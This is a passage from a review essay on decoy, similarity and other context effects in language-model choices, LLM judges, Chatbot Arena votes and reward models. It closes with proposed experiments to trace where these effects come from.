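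This loss fits Howes and colleagues' argument that comparing options improves uncertain estimates. It could also mean that Jev's yes-or-no answers are not on a common scale, so that 90% for one label means less than 90% for another. Scoring options separately need not reduce accuracy. Kev-4B, which always scores them separately, was slightly more accurate than Jev on close cases with only two options (75% against 73%), though it did worse on lists of 255.

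### Judges of chatbot answers

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama-3 models rank chatbot answers A and B together with a third answer, then replaced the third with a different one. When the third answer came last, the order of A and B reversed in 7% of cases for the larger model and 11% for the smaller one. When it came first, the rates were 14% and 17%. These rates don't measure whether the third answer helped the answer it resembled.

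The same researchers also rewrote the losing answer in each pair to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of verdicts based on scoring each answer separately. Separate scoring therefore protects against more than decoys, but Tripathi and colleagues point out that it can miss small differences. When both answers were written to follow the instructions equally well, separate scores tied at least 85% of the time and pairwise judgments at most 7%. Those ties were correct, but a designer would not want a tie if one answer were slightly better.

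The most careful test of judges concerns the similarity effect. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, collected answers to 200 prompts from eight language models, some of them close relatives such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Four small or inexpensive judges then picked the best of three answers. One list might contain answers from both Llama models and a third answer from an outside model. Another would replace the second Llama answer with one from an unrelated model of similar strength. If near-copies take choices from each other, judges should pick the outside model's answer more often, relative to the first Llama answer, when the second Llama answer is present.

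The odds did shift, by 0.10 nats on average and in the same direction for all four judges. But that figure pools choices over many prompts, and differences between prompts can have the same effect as differences between people in the pet example. Related models tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, so pooled odds can shift even if the judge obeys IIA on every prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues compared lists within prompts, the average shift fell to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Two judges still showed a clear shift of 0.12 each.

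In the PRISM data, where people rated two to four answers on one screen, a similarity effect was clear for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1. The effect was 0.40 nats. This is some evidence that near-duplicate chatbot answers split people's support, as the earlier experiments with products suggested they would, but it isn't enough to estimate reliably by how much.

Near-copies cause a different problem in pairwise data. Chatbot Arena shows people two anonymous answers and uses their votes to give each language model a Bradley–Terry score. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but the two models' results against other opponents implied only 60.3%. Across 1.8 million votes, people's choices between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as one-sided, on the log-odds scale, as the scores predicted. This is probably because people compare near-copies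 on the few details that differ, while choices between very different answers depend more on personal taste.

Reward models use the same formula, and their training data often contain pairs of answers from one language model. If people judge those pairs more decisively too, the gap between a reward model's scores for the two answers will be wrong. Bakshi and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because a reward model scores answers to one prompt, while the Arena scores average over many. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, choices between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as one-sided as predicted, but this result did not hold in the training portion alone.

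### Larger models and more reasoning

Stronger models might be less sensitive to such influences, but no study described here compares how decoys affect a wide range of current models. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. They kept the two products the same and varied the description of the occasion, such as whether the buyer deserved a treat or was making an ordinary purchase. Their "context" is therefore the occasion rather than the choice set, and they did not test for attraction, compromise or similarity effects.

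On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the description suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to this difference. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering did not reduce the effect, and increased it for two of the four.

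Theories of human choice predict that the descriptions work by making people care less about price and more about quality. Sun and colleagues also tested this in models and found both changes in only 26% of the combinations of model and description. The models' choices moved in the same direction as people's, but often not for the reason the theories give. A designer who fitted a human process model such as MDFT to a language model's choices could likewise be wrong about what produced them.

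*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also does not vary the option set. It tested 17 models as shopping agents and found that ratings, prices and persuasive messages affected the models much more than they affected people. In most of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points. Relying on ratings can be reasonable, since they carry information, but the results suggest that an assistant may overreact to whatever a seller can display. Dana's assistant would see the decoy's rating as well as B's.

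### Where the effects come from

Language models could have learned context effects from human text or in later training, or developed them because they process options together. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence for each is uneven.

A model must read options together to show an effect when in use. Kev-4B, which scores each option separately, shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats when Rajput and colleagues added a label. A small Qwen model that read all the options in its prompt shifted by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, more than Jev. It was a base model, so a model can break IIA without instruction tuning or RLHF. The systems differ in much more than how they read options, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading them together.

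Options affected one another in Jev only when they belonged to the same list, not merely when they shared a prompt. Jev's probabilities hardly changed when the same call contained up to 128 unrelated questions, and its yes-or-no answers were about the same whether the questions came together or separately. Sun and colleagues found that earlier parts of a prompt had more influence on later choices in other models. When the prompt began with eight examples of other purchases, changing all eight from practical to pleasurable raised the share of expensive choices on the next product from 49% to 74%.

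Joint reading also doesn't explain the direction of the effects. Jev showed a similarity effect, GPT-4 an attraction effect and the digital twins a reversed compromise effect, though all of them read their options together. Training on human text could explain the direction, either because the text records many choices that people made or because it describes the decoy effect itself. The organ donation result supports the second possibility for well-known experiments. Itzhak and colleagues leave this open for their models and suggest searching the pretraining and tuning data for similar questions.

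A system can also learn the effects without human examples. Chen and colleagues' artificial agent did so because comparing options helped it choose well when its calculations were noisy. A language model that learns to pick correct answers from lists might acquire decoy effects for the same reason, and removing them could then make it less accurate.

Researchers could separate these explanations by training small models from scratch on written records of simulated shoppers' choices. In one set of records, shoppers would give each option a fixed score and ignore decoys, while in the other, decoys would shift their choices as in the running example. If models trained on the first set still favoured the target when a decoy was present, reading options together would be enough to produce the effect. If only models trained on the second set did, the effect would have come from the choices in the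 text.

A second experiment would test whether models learn decoy effects from preference training. Researchers would train two copies of one pretrained model on the same lists of options, all containing decoys. The labels for the first copy would be people's choices from those lists, while the labels for the second would be based on ratings people gave to each option alone. A stronger decoy effect in the first copy would show that it had learned the annotators' context effects. If both copies changed equally, something else about the training would be responsible.

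The tests should use new products, since a model may have been trained on the published results for old ones. They should also compare lists with mirror-image decoys and put the options in every order, so that a habit of picking the last option isn't mistaken for a response to the decoy. Testing would be cheap, as the main run of Rajput and colleagues' study cost $6.79 for 284,463 calls. Training the models would cost more, but designers would learn from the result what to change. If the effect came from annotators' choices, designers could collect labels differently. If it came from reading options together, new labels would not remove it, and designers would have to score options separately or accept that scores depend somewhat on the list.
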